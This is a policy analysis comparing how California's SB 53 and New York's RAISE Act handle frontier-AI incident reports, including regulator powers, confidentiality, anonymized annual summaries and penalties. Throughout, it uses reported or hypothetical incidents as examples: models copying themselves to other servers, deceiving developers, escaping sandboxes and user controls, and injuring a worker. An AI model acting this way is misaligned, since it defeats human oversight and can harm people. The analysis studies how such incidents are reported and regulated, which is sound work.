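DIGIT reports to the DFS superintendent. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, whom Governor Hochul introduced as deputy director on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School, Spangler reports. That experience is useful for writing forms and rules, but DIGIT will need other people who can judge whether a company's account of its model's behavior is plausible.

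Large frontier developers register through the office's RAISE Portal. The state did not name any company that has to register when it announced the portal's opening in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

The New York State Senate's text of the act requires a company to file a disclosure statement with its names and addresses and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company need only list owners of at least 50%, which most public companies don't have. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

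DIGIT may also be able to use the registration form to ask which frontier models a company uses internally, because the act requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A company that started using a new model would then have to update its statement, so officials might learn of an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies could object that the registration section covers only their identity and ownership. That objection has some force, since every item the section lists concerns one or the other, but the quoted words contain no such limit.

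Large frontier developers also pay for the office. DFS divides the cost of administering the act among them in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares are equal or based on something like revenue. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although they must also report incidents.

Under this arrangement, DIGIT does not have to compete for general state funds as Cal OES does. But a few companies will pay for the staff who oversee them, and they would probably complain about the cost if the office grew, for example by hiring 20 engineers.

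A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of DIGIT's costs. This resembles a license, but the act doesn't let DIGIT refuse or revoke a statement because it considers a model dangerous. A company that fails to register faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that must register. DIGIT can also collect any unpaid share, so refusing to register saves no money. The state has to go to court for larger penalties. That is the job of the Attorney General's new AI unit, announced on 17 November according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

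### The powers side by side

| Power under the AI law | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Review developers' incident reports | Must do so | Must do so |
| Make rules | Only to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's | To implement any part of the act, and to consider new reporting or publication requirements |
| Require more information after an incident | No | Not directly, but probably by making a rule |
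| Refuse a company's schedule for internal-use summaries | No | Yes |
| Inspect offices, computers or models | No | No |
| Order a company to pause or repair a model | No | No |
| Fine a company without going to court | No | Only over registration and fees |
| Recommend changes to the law | Not required to | Yes, to any part of it |

Suppose both offices receive a report that a model copied itself to another server and misled the company's staff about it. An official at Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and does not require any action afterward. She can ask the company whether the copy is still running, and if it declines to answer, she can pass the report to another agency. She cannot demand the model's logs, visit the company or order it to delete the copy.

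An official at DIGIT can do little more at first than one at Cal OES, but DIGIT could later make a rule requiring answers. Cal OES would have to ask the legislature for a new law to require them.

Both offices can improve their forms without new powers. The laws require a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four standard items, which leaves room for optional questions. Cal OES could ask whether the danger is continuing and which model was involved. A company could leave these questions blank, but they would show a cooperative engineer what information officials want.

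### How far New York's rules could go

The RAISE Act lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would further safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after an incident, companies' plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of their safety frameworks.

A company might argue that DIGIT may only consider such requirements, not impose them. That argument seems weak, because authorizing an office to consider rules it could never adopt would have little point. DIGIT probably cannot change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the legislature wrote that definition into the act. It might get a similar result by creating a separate duty to report events such as the theft of model weights. The company would then argue that DIGIT was using a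 rule to restore what lawmakers had removed from the 2025 bill.

Rules about safety measures themselves would be harder to defend. When Hochul introduced Gilman, she said the state could also look into safeguards like a "kill switch" for AI systems. A requirement to report whether a company can shut down its models, and how quickly, would fit the wording of the act. But a requirement to build a shutdown mechanism concerns neither reporting nor publication, so DIGIT would need either a court to read the act broadly or a new statute. Its authority to conduct inspections is similarly doubtful. DIGIT could perhaps make a company send it documents, but nothing in the act suggests that its staff may enter an office or run tests on an unreleased model.

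### California's attempt to verify

The lack of inspections matters especially in California, where supporters present SB 53 as a policy of "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues write that this approach lets companies design their own precautions and gives government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. ARI objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

ARI describes Cal OES's powers more accurately. Cal OES can compare a company's summary with the company's published framework, or with what an employee has told the Attorney General if that office shares the information. It cannot examine the model, and the final law does not require an independent auditor to examine it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

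Newsom seems to agree that the law is modest. ARI quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough". *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. But a governor's order cannot normally give an agency powers over private companies beyond those in statute, so Cal OES would probably need legislation to inspect a developer or stop a model.

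### The DFS system for cyber incidents

DFS already requires the banks, insurers and other financial companies it supervises to report cyber incidents within 72 hours under its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500. Since December 2023, they have also had to report ransom payments.

These notices are one part of a much larger set of duties. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), a consultancy's guide for companies preparing for an examination, lists many of them:

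- written security policies
- a tested plan for responding to incidents
- multi-factor authentication for everyone who uses the company's systems
- an inventory of its information technology
- annual certification

The guide also describes the evidence that DFS examiners typically request for each requirement.

A notice can be short and still useful because these other duties give DFS more ways to find out what went wrong. If a bank reports that an intruder got in with a stolen password, DFS can check whether the bank had certified that it used multi-factor authentication, and an examiner can ask for proof.

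DIGIT will receive notices on the same deadline without most of this support. The RAISE Act sets no technical standards for controlling a model and provides for no examiners. The nearest substitute is the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow, but DIGIT can use it to identify a breach only if it is specific. An example would be a framework that requires two people to approve every transfer of model weights, followed by an incident report describing a transfer that nobody approved.

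DFS's experience may also transfer poorly because the incidents are so different. Its staff hear about stolen passwords and ransomware from many companies, so they can compare cases and recognize common causes. DIGIT will hear from a handful of companies, perhaps once or twice a year, about events that may have no precedent.

DFS can, however, act on an AI report through the companies it already supervises. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model may be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. If an incident report showed that a widely used model had begun evading its users' controls, DFS could ask banks and insurers whether they used the model and what they were doing about the problem, though it could not withdraw the model. Cal OES could send similar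 warnings through its cybersecurity center, but it does not supervise the companies that would receive them.

### Where to put the experts

The main argument for building up AI expertise at Cal OES is that the office is used to acting quickly with other agencies. If a model interfered with a power grid, the state would need people who could reach the utility, the police and local governments within minutes, and who understood what the model might do next. Separate emergency and AI teams would have to work out how to coordinate during the crisis.

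But most of what the law sends to Cal OES is not urgent. Internal-use summaries arrive on a schedule, an ordinary incident report may be 15 days old, and companies need not send it emergency disclosures. Reading summaries is slow work that requires someone to remember what the company wrote last quarter, and an agency that also handles wildfires can easily postpone it.

Cal OES's record on another technical project also gives some reason for concern. The agency once expected to finish a digital replacement for the state's 911 system by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $456.6 million, and the completion date is now 2030. Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee wrote that Cal OES's earlier updates had left out or understated significant problems. That criticism matters here because lawmakers will depend on Cal OES to tell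 them about incidents that companies report in confidence, although a telephone network otherwise has little in common with AI incident reporting.

DFS is better suited to continuous oversight because it is used to questioning companies and can now charge AI developers for the cost of doing so. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the RAISE Act extends the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance. DFS's links with other financial regulators may also help. Narayan suggests that states could exchange AI reports through a platform these regulators already use.

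The law firm Jones Walker says DFS has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. This may encourage companies to report on time, but it may also lead their lawyers to cut each report down to the legal minimum. American aviation partly avoids this problem because NASA, which collects the confidential safety reports, does not regulate airlines. California's arrangement is a little closer to that model because Cal OES has no power to punish anyone. The advantage is probably small, since Cal OES can pass what it learns to other agencies.

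A more basic objection to DFS is that expertise in supervising banks does not help anyone interpret a model's deception. New York could get some of the technical knowledge needed from universities. The state is setting up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. SUNY describes it as a public center for technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI models. Its researchers could help DIGIT decide what to ask. Letting them read the companies' internal-use summaries would be harder, because DIGIT must take reasonable precautions to limit access to authorized personnel.

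DFS seems the better place for a permanent team, because most reports will need patient questioning more than an emergency response. The case for DFS depends on whom DIGIT hires after Gilman. Three or four people who had tested frontier models could read a two-sentence summary and know what difficult questions to ask the company. If the office hires only lawyers and compliance staff, they could check whether a report arrived on time and contained all four items, but not whether its explanation makes sense. Cal OES would still need someone who could explain an AI incident to emergency staff at short notice.

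## Who may see a report

SB 53 exempts AI incident reports from the California Public Records Act, and the RAISE Act exempts them from New York's Freedom of Information Law. These records laws otherwise let anyone request a state agency's records. Cal OES and DIGIT may share the reports with other parts of government but don't have to.

### The public-records exemptions

California exempts incident reports submitted to Cal OES, companies' reports on risks from internal use, and covered employees' reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) contains matching exemptions for the first two. An exemption for employees' reports is unnecessary there because the RAISE Act created no channel for them.

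Cal OES would therefore refuse a journalist who asked for every report from OpenAI. The exemption covers the reports but not every record about them, so she might do better asking for the number of reports received, the procedures Cal OES is writing for extreme AI incidents, or its emails with companies about whether an event qualified. The agency might refuse some of these requests too, but it would need other grounds.

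A company's incident report is exempt only if the company submits it to Cal OES or DIGIT. If a company makes an emergency disclosure to a city police department, the exemption's wording does not cover the police's copy, although police can often withhold records of an investigation.

The reports could show whether the same failure keeps recurring at different companies, but researchers will see only the anonymized annual summaries and whatever the companies choose to publish. Companies publish little; CalMatters cites a study by Rishi Bommasani's group at Stanford in which only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

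A company harmed by an AI model has the strongest reason to see the incident report but no more right to see it than anyone else. If a model breaks into a bank's systems and the model's developer reports the incident, neither law requires the developer or the agency to tell the bank that the report exists. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law, so the bank could sue. It could then ask the court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report and the underlying logs, because an exemption from records requests does not normally protect a document from a court order. But the bank must first find out whose model was responsible, and the report may be the only document that links the model to the break-in.

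The exemptions also cover reports from the public, so a company that suffers a break-in can report it to the state in confidence. But both exemptions protect a report "of a critical safety incident". If the break-in turns out not to qualify, as most would not, someone could argue that the exemption never applied. The same argument could apply when a developer reports a doubtful case as a precaution. A court would probably protect these reports anyway, since otherwise nobody could know when filing whether a report was confidential. The agencies could remove some of the doubt by announcing that they will treat every submission as exempt.

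### Where the agencies may send reports

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pass reports on | Cal OES or the Attorney General | DIGIT |
| What they may pass on | Incident reports and covered employees' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| Who may receive them | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities" |
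| Secrecy and security risks | The sender must "strongly consider" them | DIGIT may consider them |
| The state's Attorney General | May receive reports like other state agencies | DIGIT must consider sending reports and summaries |

CalMatters writes that California will share the contents of reports with lawmakers and the Governor instead of the public. The law permits this sharing but does not require it. Cal OES could receive a report of a model deceiving its developer and send it to nobody. The Governor would then learn about it from the annual summary, if at all. CalMatters adds that officials may receive redacted versions, without what companies call trade secrets. A company can ask for redactions, but the agency forwarding the report decides whether to make them.

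The sender in California must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not specify how serious a risk must be to outweigh the benefits of sharing. The clause also does not require the Attorney General, when forwarding an employee's report, to consider the risk that a reader who knows the company could guess who wrote it.

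California's list of recipients does not include cities, counties, other states or foreign governments. Cal OES works with local governments in every disaster, but the clause does not expressly allow it to send a county health department the report of an incident at the county's own hospital. Cal OES could probably still warn the county in its own words, because the clause concerns the reports themselves.

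New York's phrase "other governmental entities" has no such limits. DIGIT could send a report to Cal OES, a federal agency, a city or perhaps a foreign government. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its close allies should exchange selected information about AI incidents. They note that the European Union's AI Act lets European authorities make confidentiality agreements with other countries, and that Europe's AI Office will soon hold information useful to American officials. With only one announced employee, DIGIT is unlikely to start such an exchange, but New York's wording would allow it to take part in one.

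DIGIT must weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It must also consider sending reports and summaries to the state Attorney General, who was the original choice to receive them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers chose the DFS office instead to align with California. The Attorney General's new AI unit would be the natural recipient. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will investigate potential harms and enforce state AI laws.

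In California, sharing between the two offices matters more because employees report to the Attorney General and companies report to Cal OES. If an employee told the Attorney General that a company had hidden an incident, Cal OES's files would show whether the company had reported it. The law allows the two offices to compare their files but does not require it.

Neither law provides for sending reports to private companies. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, since a software flaw can affect many users. The agencies can probably issue a general warning that leaves out the developer's name and any secrets. For example, if AI agents escaped through a flaw in a widely used program, Cal OES could advise other users to update it.

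### Two gaps in the wording on internal-use summaries

California's sharing clause covers incident reports and covered employees' reports, but not internal-use summaries. The next subdivision, which contains the public-records exemption, lists all three. The simplest reading is that lawmakers wanted the summaries to stay at Cal OES. Another part of the section supports this reading by requiring Cal OES to limit access to people with "a specific need to know".

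The omission may instead be an oversight. Lawmakers created the confidential summaries only in the last weeks before the vote and could have forgotten to add them to the list. Cal OES can arguably share them anyway. Permission to share two kinds of document does not necessarily forbid sharing a third, and the need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without specifying whose, so it might cover a federal expert on AI and nuclear weapons who needs the information.

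Cal OES will probably take the cautious view, because an official who wrongly keeps a summary confidential is less likely to get into trouble than one who wrongly releases it. Cal OES could then send the Governor a report of a model's deception if it met the conditions for a critical safety incident, but might have to keep the deception from him if it fell just short and appeared only in a summary. Arnold and Llerena call such restrictions confusing, since assessments of internal use may be the most likely source of information about threats to national security. They mention Illinois, which has a similar reporting law, but their criticism applies equally to California. New York's lawmakers avoided the problem by adding summaries to the sharing clause.

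New York's exemption has a different problem, a mismatched cross-reference. It covers reports on internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send these summaries is in section 1422, as is the exemption. Section 1421, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), deals with documents that companies must publish, such as their safety frameworks.

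The error almost certainly arose when New York copied California's exemption. California's exemption correctly refers to its transparency section, 22757.12, which contains the duty to send summaries. New York moved that duty to its reporting section but kept a reference to the transparency section.

DIGIT probably does not have to release the summaries. A requester could argue that the legislature exempted only documents under section 1421, but that reading would leave the exemption with little or nothing to protect, and section 1422 requires DIGIT to let companies submit the summaries "confidentially" and to restrict access to them. The Freedom of Information Law also has a general exemption for trade secrets and similar commercial information. Still, New York courts read exemptions narrowly, so a newspaper might sue for the summaries.

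A second drafting error makes the problem slightly worse. New York exempts any "report" that DIGIT sends to another governmental entity, but the preceding sentences of the statute distinguish between reports and summaries. Neither exemption, read literally, covers a summary that DIGIT has sent to the Attorney General. The legislature could fix both errors by changing a section number and adding a few words, and DIGIT can recommend these changes.

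### Sharing reports through a financial regulators' platform

New York could send its reports to other states one at a time, but it exempts them only from its own records law. If a copy went to Texas, for example, Texas law would determine whether a journalist could get it. DIGIT could ask the receiving agency to promise confidentiality, but a state agency generally cannot promise to ignore its own state's records law.

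In September 2026, Narayan proposed that New York could get around such obstacles, without new legislation, by sharing the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The best-known system of this kind is the Nationwide Mortgage Licensing System and Registry (NMLS), which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies.

The legal basis would be New York's law, which already lets DIGIT send reports and summaries to other governmental entities, and a federal statute that would protect them on the platform. Justia's *Confidentiality of information* (2019) states that material that is confidential under state or federal law stays confidential after someone submits it to NMLS, and that regulators across the country can share it without losing that protection. PolicyRisk's *Confidentiality of Information* adds that nobody can obtain such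 material through a subpoena or use it as evidence in a private lawsuit.

Money services businesses, such as companies that transfer money abroad, also file regular reports through the system. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing* explains that all state regulators can see each company's confidential data, while the public gets only aggregated figures. An AI version could work similarly. If DIGIT uploaded a report that a model had started evading its users' controls, a banking regulator in Ohio could ask local banks whether they used the model.

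The main limit is that the federal statute covers only officials who oversee mortgages or financial services, and Cal OES oversees neither. California's financial regulator could read a report from New York, but if it passed the report to Cal OES, the report might lose its federal protection. Most state attorneys general, emergency agencies and governors would have the same problem, although they may need the information more than a banking regulator does.

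The statute also might not protect AI reports at all. Its wording, "any information or material" provided to the system, is broad enough to include them, but it is part of a law on mortgage licensing. Money transfer is at least a financial service, whereas a court might hesitate to apply the statute to a report about a model that copied itself to another server. New York's own provision on the system, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 599-Q*, concerns information from people who arrange mortgages, so it offers AI developers little help.

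Other limits are practical. The exchange would mostly run one way, since California's sharing clause does not include other states. DIGIT must restrict access to internal-use summaries to authorized personnel, which would be hard to reconcile with opening them to regulators in 50 states. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. A bank that sued over a break-in could not get the platform's copy of the report, though it could presumably request the developer's own records.

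Narayan's idea is promising for incident reports, particularly those about models that banks and insurers use. It would not create a national system for AI safety reports, because the people who would have to respond to most serious incidents could not use it. For them, DIGIT would do better to make separate agreements with a few agencies, starting with Cal OES.

### Candor and outside scrutiny

The usual argument for confidentiality is that companies will be more open if competitors, journalists and lawyers cannot read their reports. Some reports could also be dangerous to publish, because an exact account of how an agent escaped from a sandbox might help someone else's agent escape. Arnold and Llerena, who want companies to report much more, agree that disclosure laws need clear rules on confidentiality.

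But confidentiality can make companies more candid only where they have a choice about what to disclose. An incident report must contain the same four items whether or not the public can see it, and a cautious lawyer will keep it short in either case. Confidentiality should have more effect on internal-use summaries, which have no minimum content, and on answers to an official's questions, which a company can decline to give. It may also affect whether a company reports deception, because the company must judge whether the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe. More companies would decide that it doesn't if reporting it brought bad publicity.

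How much harm secrecy does depends on how much the agencies can work out alone. Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face break-in, many of the most useful questions came from academics, skeptics on the internet, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Cal OES asked for two positions to handle SB 53 reports. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES about the break-in, those two people would have had to think of these questions themselves.

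Outsiders also cannot check the agencies. If an official misreads a serious report or leaves it unread, no journalist or researcher will notice. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is complying either, since silence could mean that the company had no incident to report or that it failed to report one.

The states could publish more and still keep most of the benefits of confidentiality. When an incident has killed or injured someone, the agency could publish the company's four-item report after perhaps 90 days, without any details that would help an attacker. The company would find it hard to deny that the incident was reportable, so publication should not discourage many reports. Internal-use summaries, answers to follow-up questions and reports of deception could stay confidential, because companies have the most freedom to withhold that information.

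## The annual anonymized summaries

Cal OES and DIGIT must each write an annual summary of the critical safety incidents they have reviewed. Because the incident reports are confidential, most legislators and everyone outside government will probably learn about the incidents only from these summaries.

### What each law requires

The requirements below come from SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, and from the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act.

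| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| First summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Contents | Anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its last summary | The same for DIGIT, plus anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety, any recommended changes to the act, and other relevant developments |
| Recipients | The Governor and the Legislature | The governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chair and ranking member of one technology committee in each chamber |
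| Publication | Required by a separate statute | Not required by the act's reporting section |

Both agencies must leave out information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits them from releasing. This is stricter than California's rule for forwarding full reports within government, which only requires Cal OES to consider such risks. The exclusions don't cover embarrassment, so a company could not block a sentence merely because it made the company look careless.

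Neither law defines "anonymized" or "aggregated". CalMatters expects that the public will not learn which AI models pose a threat.

Each summary covers the incidents the agency reviewed during that period, regardless of when they happened. If Cal OES received a report on 20 December 2026 and reviewed it in early January 2027, the incident would first appear in the summary due in January 2028. A report from the public is included only if the agency chooses to review it. Under the broader July 2025 draft of SB 53, the Attorney General would have published a summary of "all critical incident and whistleblower reports", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has the Attorney General summarize employees' reports separately.

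Cal OES does not have to cover the companies' internal-use summaries, although these may contain most of what the state knows about unreleased models. DIGIT could discuss them in general terms as information relevant to frontier model safety.

### Whether the public will see the summaries

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send its summary to the Legislature under section 9795 of the Government Code. SB 53 doesn't mention publication, but section 9795 requires state agencies to post such reports on their websites, as Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795* shows. Cal OES must also send every legislator an abstract of no more than one page. Legislators receive the full document only if they ask for it.

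The public will be able to see whether Cal OES files on time. The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal office, must keep an online list of agencies' required reports, with the dates they were due and filed, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*. The State of California's entry for this summary gives a due date every January through 2038. Readers may have to wait for the summaries, since Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists the cybersecurity center's report on its activities in the 2023–24 fiscal year among the reports for 2025.

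In New York, DIGIT has to send its summary only to the nine officials in the table. It may also publish it, and has little reason not to, since it must remove sensitive information anyway. If it didn't, a journalist could request the summary under the Freedom of Information Law. DIGIT's one argument for refusing would be that the act exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity", and the governor is arguably such an entity. A court would probably not apply this to the annual summary, because the exemption appears in the provision on forwarding incident reports.

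### Two reports from five companies

Anonymity is difficult when only a few companies could have filed a report. Suppose the law covers five developers, A to E, and two of them file one report each in a year. Company B reports that a model deceived its staff during internal use. Company D reports that its released model escaped a customer's control and injured a warehouse worker. The agency might publish this table:

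| Category | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury from stolen weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injury from loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deception of the developer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table doesn't name the companies, so a reader with no other information would give each one a 1 in 5 chance of having reported the deception.

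But suppose the reader remembers that B postponed a product that spring and that no other company did. Assume a developer has a 60% chance of delaying a product in a year when it reports deception, and a 10% chance otherwise. To compare B with C, the reader needs to know how well each company's guilt would explain the news:

- If B filed the report, the chance that B delays and C does not is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
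- If C filed it, the chance of the same outcome is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

B is therefore 13.5 times as likely as each of A, C, D and E to have filed the report. One product delay has raised the chance that B filed it from 20% to 13.5 ÷ (13.5 + 4), or about 77%.

A public disclosure can reveal which company an anonymized incident belongs to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model's escape to GitHub, KQED reported. If that escape had been reportable and the annual table had listed only one incident involving internal use, most readers would have guessed that it was OpenAI's.

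Companies can also expose one another by denying that they filed anything. If A, C and E tell reporters they had no incidents, only B and D remain as possible filers. News coverage of the warehouse accident would then link D to the other report.

Readers would learn from the table that B had found deception serious enough to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. B had never announced this, and might have blamed its delay on technical problems. A company that expects this kind of disclosure has another reason to decide that a doubtful case does not qualify.

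### Withholding small counts

Government agencies often protect the privacy of people in small groups by withholding low counts. For example, researchers who use patient data from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs Medicare, may publish zeros but not counts from 1 to 10. They must also withhold other figures from which a reader could calculate such a count.

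If Cal OES or DIGIT followed this rule, every figure in the example except the zeros would disappear. Readers would learn that loss of control and deception had each occurred at least once, but not whether there had been two incidents or ten. With five developers, a category would pass 10 only if they averaged more than two such reports each in a year, so the table could stay mostly blank for a decade.

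Neither AI law sets a minimum count, and the agencies should not borrow one designed for patients. A patient's medical history deserves more protection than the reputation of a company with $500 million in revenue. In a year with two reports, a better compromise would be to publish the total but not the categories. Readers would know that the channel was in use, but they could infer much less from B's product delay because they would not know that any company had reported deception.

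### Pooling years and describing causes

The agencies could publish the total every year and the categories only every third year. After three years there might be six reports, three of them about deception, and several product delays that could correspond to them, so a reader would find it harder to match a report to a company.

Pooling works only if the periods do not overlap. If one table showed two cases of deception through 2028 and the next showed three through 2029, anyone could subtract to find the single case from 2029. Pooling is also slow. At two reports a year, the total would not pass 10 until the sixth year. Combining California's figures with New York's would not speed this up, because a company covered by both laws would normally report the same incident to both states.

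The bigger drawback is the delay. By the time the agency published a breakdown for 2027 to 2029, companies would probably have replaced the models involved in the first incidents, perhaps several times. A breakdown that old could help someone study the law, but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

Describing causes without naming companies could preserve more of the value. In the example, the agency might write:

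In the incidents we reviewed, models had access to equipment or systems their tasks did not require. Developers should check what their agents can access before letting them work unsupervised.

An engineer at company A could act on this description immediately. It covers both incidents, so it also meets the requirement to aggregate information. A paragraph about the deception alone would be more informative, but one incident is hard to call an aggregate, and the details might identify B.

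The agencies may not know enough to write even two sentences like these, because developers' reports don't have to give the cause of an incident. The agencies would also have to leave out the cause if publishing it would help attackers exploit a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed.

### What a count of zero could mean

California's first summary may well report no incidents. The CalMatters transcript of the August 2026 Assembly hearing contains no sign that Cal OES had received any incident reports by then.

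A zero would look strange beside the state's other statements. On 18 November the Governor of California cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. There are at least four ways to reconcile the two:

- **No reportable incidents:** the year was free of deaths, injuries and dangerous deception involving frontier models.
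- **A narrow trigger:** serious incidents happened, but the law did not require companies to report them.
- **Non-compliance:** a company hid a reportable incident, misjudged it or never noticed it.
- **A backlog:** a company filed a report, but Cal OES had not yet reviewed it.

The narrow reporting trigger best explains a count of zero for 2026, since Cal OES did not consider even the Hugging Face break-in reportable. Non-compliance is harder to rule out, because a model may have deceived its developer without anyone outside the company knowing.

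The number of reports alone is weak evidence of whether companies are complying. Suppose reportable incidents happen independently, at an average of one a year. The chance of a year with no reports is 37% if companies report every incident and 61% if they report only half. A year with no reports is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower reporting rate.

Five annual summaries in a row with no incidents would be stronger evidence of underreporting than one. If reportable incidents happened once a year on average, the chance of five zeros would be about 0.7% with full reporting and 8% if only half were reported. But if they happened only once a decade, the chance would be 61% even with full reporting. Since nobody knows how often such incidents happen, a string of zeros could not show whether developers were reporting them all.

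### Figures that would explain a zero

A few additional figures would make a zero much easier to interpret:

| Figure | What it would help readers judge |
|---|---|
| Reports received, from developers and from the public | Whether anyone uses the channel |
| Reports reviewed and reports still waiting | Whether there is a backlog |
| Reports found to be below the threshold, with reasons | Whether the definition leaves out events that people thought serious |
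| Publicly known incidents that the agency examined without receiving a report | Whether companies failed to report or had no duty to |
| Large developers that sent internal-use summaries | Whether companies comply with a duty that does not depend on an incident |

Suppose Cal OES received seven reports and found that none qualified, five because nobody was hurt and two because the models were not powerful enough. The official count would be zero, but legislators would have good reason to reconsider the definition. If instead a hospital had reported an injury that clearly qualified, and the developer had known about it but not filed a report, the problem would be non-compliance.

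Figures cannot reveal an incident that nobody told the state about. The Attorney General's summary might help if it showed that employees had reported hidden incidents in a year when Cal OES counted none.

To count reports below the threshold, the agencies would have to decide which reports qualify, and neither law explicitly asks them to do that. Cal OES can evidently make such judgments, since it made one about OpenAI, although it is not known to have received a report.

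DIGIT can publish all these figures because it may include anything relevant to frontier model safety. California's law is less clear. SB 53 requires information about critical safety incidents, and a report below the threshold does not describe one, so a cautious lawyer at Cal OES might leave such reports out of the summary. That seems unnecessary, because the law appears to set a minimum and a count alone would not normally compromise trade secrets or security. The public-records exemption does not prevent Cal OES from publishing the count either.

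### What legislators could learn

Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that lawmakers don't have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. The annual summary is the only regular document in which Cal OES must pass evidence from incident reports to the Legislature, but it will be weak evidence about how dangerous the models are.

Even a large change from one year to the next could be due to chance. If companies file an average of two reports a year, they will file four or more in about one year out of seven, even if the underlying risk stays the same. Legislators would also struggle to tell whether a rise came from more dangerous models, more use of the same models or better reporting.

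CalMatters suggested that California's summary might clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction. The summary could do this for attacks that injure someone, but it would probably omit a case where a model broke into a water company's network without hurting anyone, even though legislators would want to know about it.

The summary could be more useful as a prompt for questions. Cal OES may send the Legislature the incident reports themselves, so a committee chair who read that one model had deceived its developer could ask for that report and a confidential briefing. A count of one is enough for this purpose, but if Cal OES withheld the number to protect the company, the chair might not know there was anything to ask about.

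New York's legislators should get more from DIGIT's summary, because it can include recommendations to change the act. DIGIT must anonymize only the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, so it could also use published accounts to discuss an incident like the Hugging Face break-in by name. It could then explain why the act did not cover the incident and propose new wording.

The Governor of California's November announcement included a recommendation to expand incident reporting, before the first summary was due. The state's Government Operations Agency had consulted Cal OES and outside experts on the proposals. If the January summary reports no incidents, that could support expansion if Cal OES explains that serious events fell below the threshold, but without that explanation, opponents could cite it as a sign that there was little to report. Most legislators will receive only the one-page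 abstract, so Cal OES should state there how many reports it received and why none qualified.

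## Penalties and the attorneys general

Only large frontier developers risk a civil penalty for hiding a critical safety incident, and only if the state finds out. In both states, the Attorney General must sue to collect the penalty.

California does not appear to have sought any penalties under SB 53 so far. When it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, it used older, more general laws.

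### What the states can punish

The terms below come from the California Legislature's text of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| What the amount depends on | Severity | Severity |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Only the Attorney General | The Attorney General |
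| Which developers may have to pay | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |

Both laws penalize a company that fails to report an incident "as required". This covers late reports, such as one that arrives on day 40 in California, as well as missing ones. The same clauses cover missing internal-use summaries, breaches of a company's own safety framework and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company reported that its monitoring had caught a deceptive model, when an engineer had noticed it by chance, the state could sue over the false statement.

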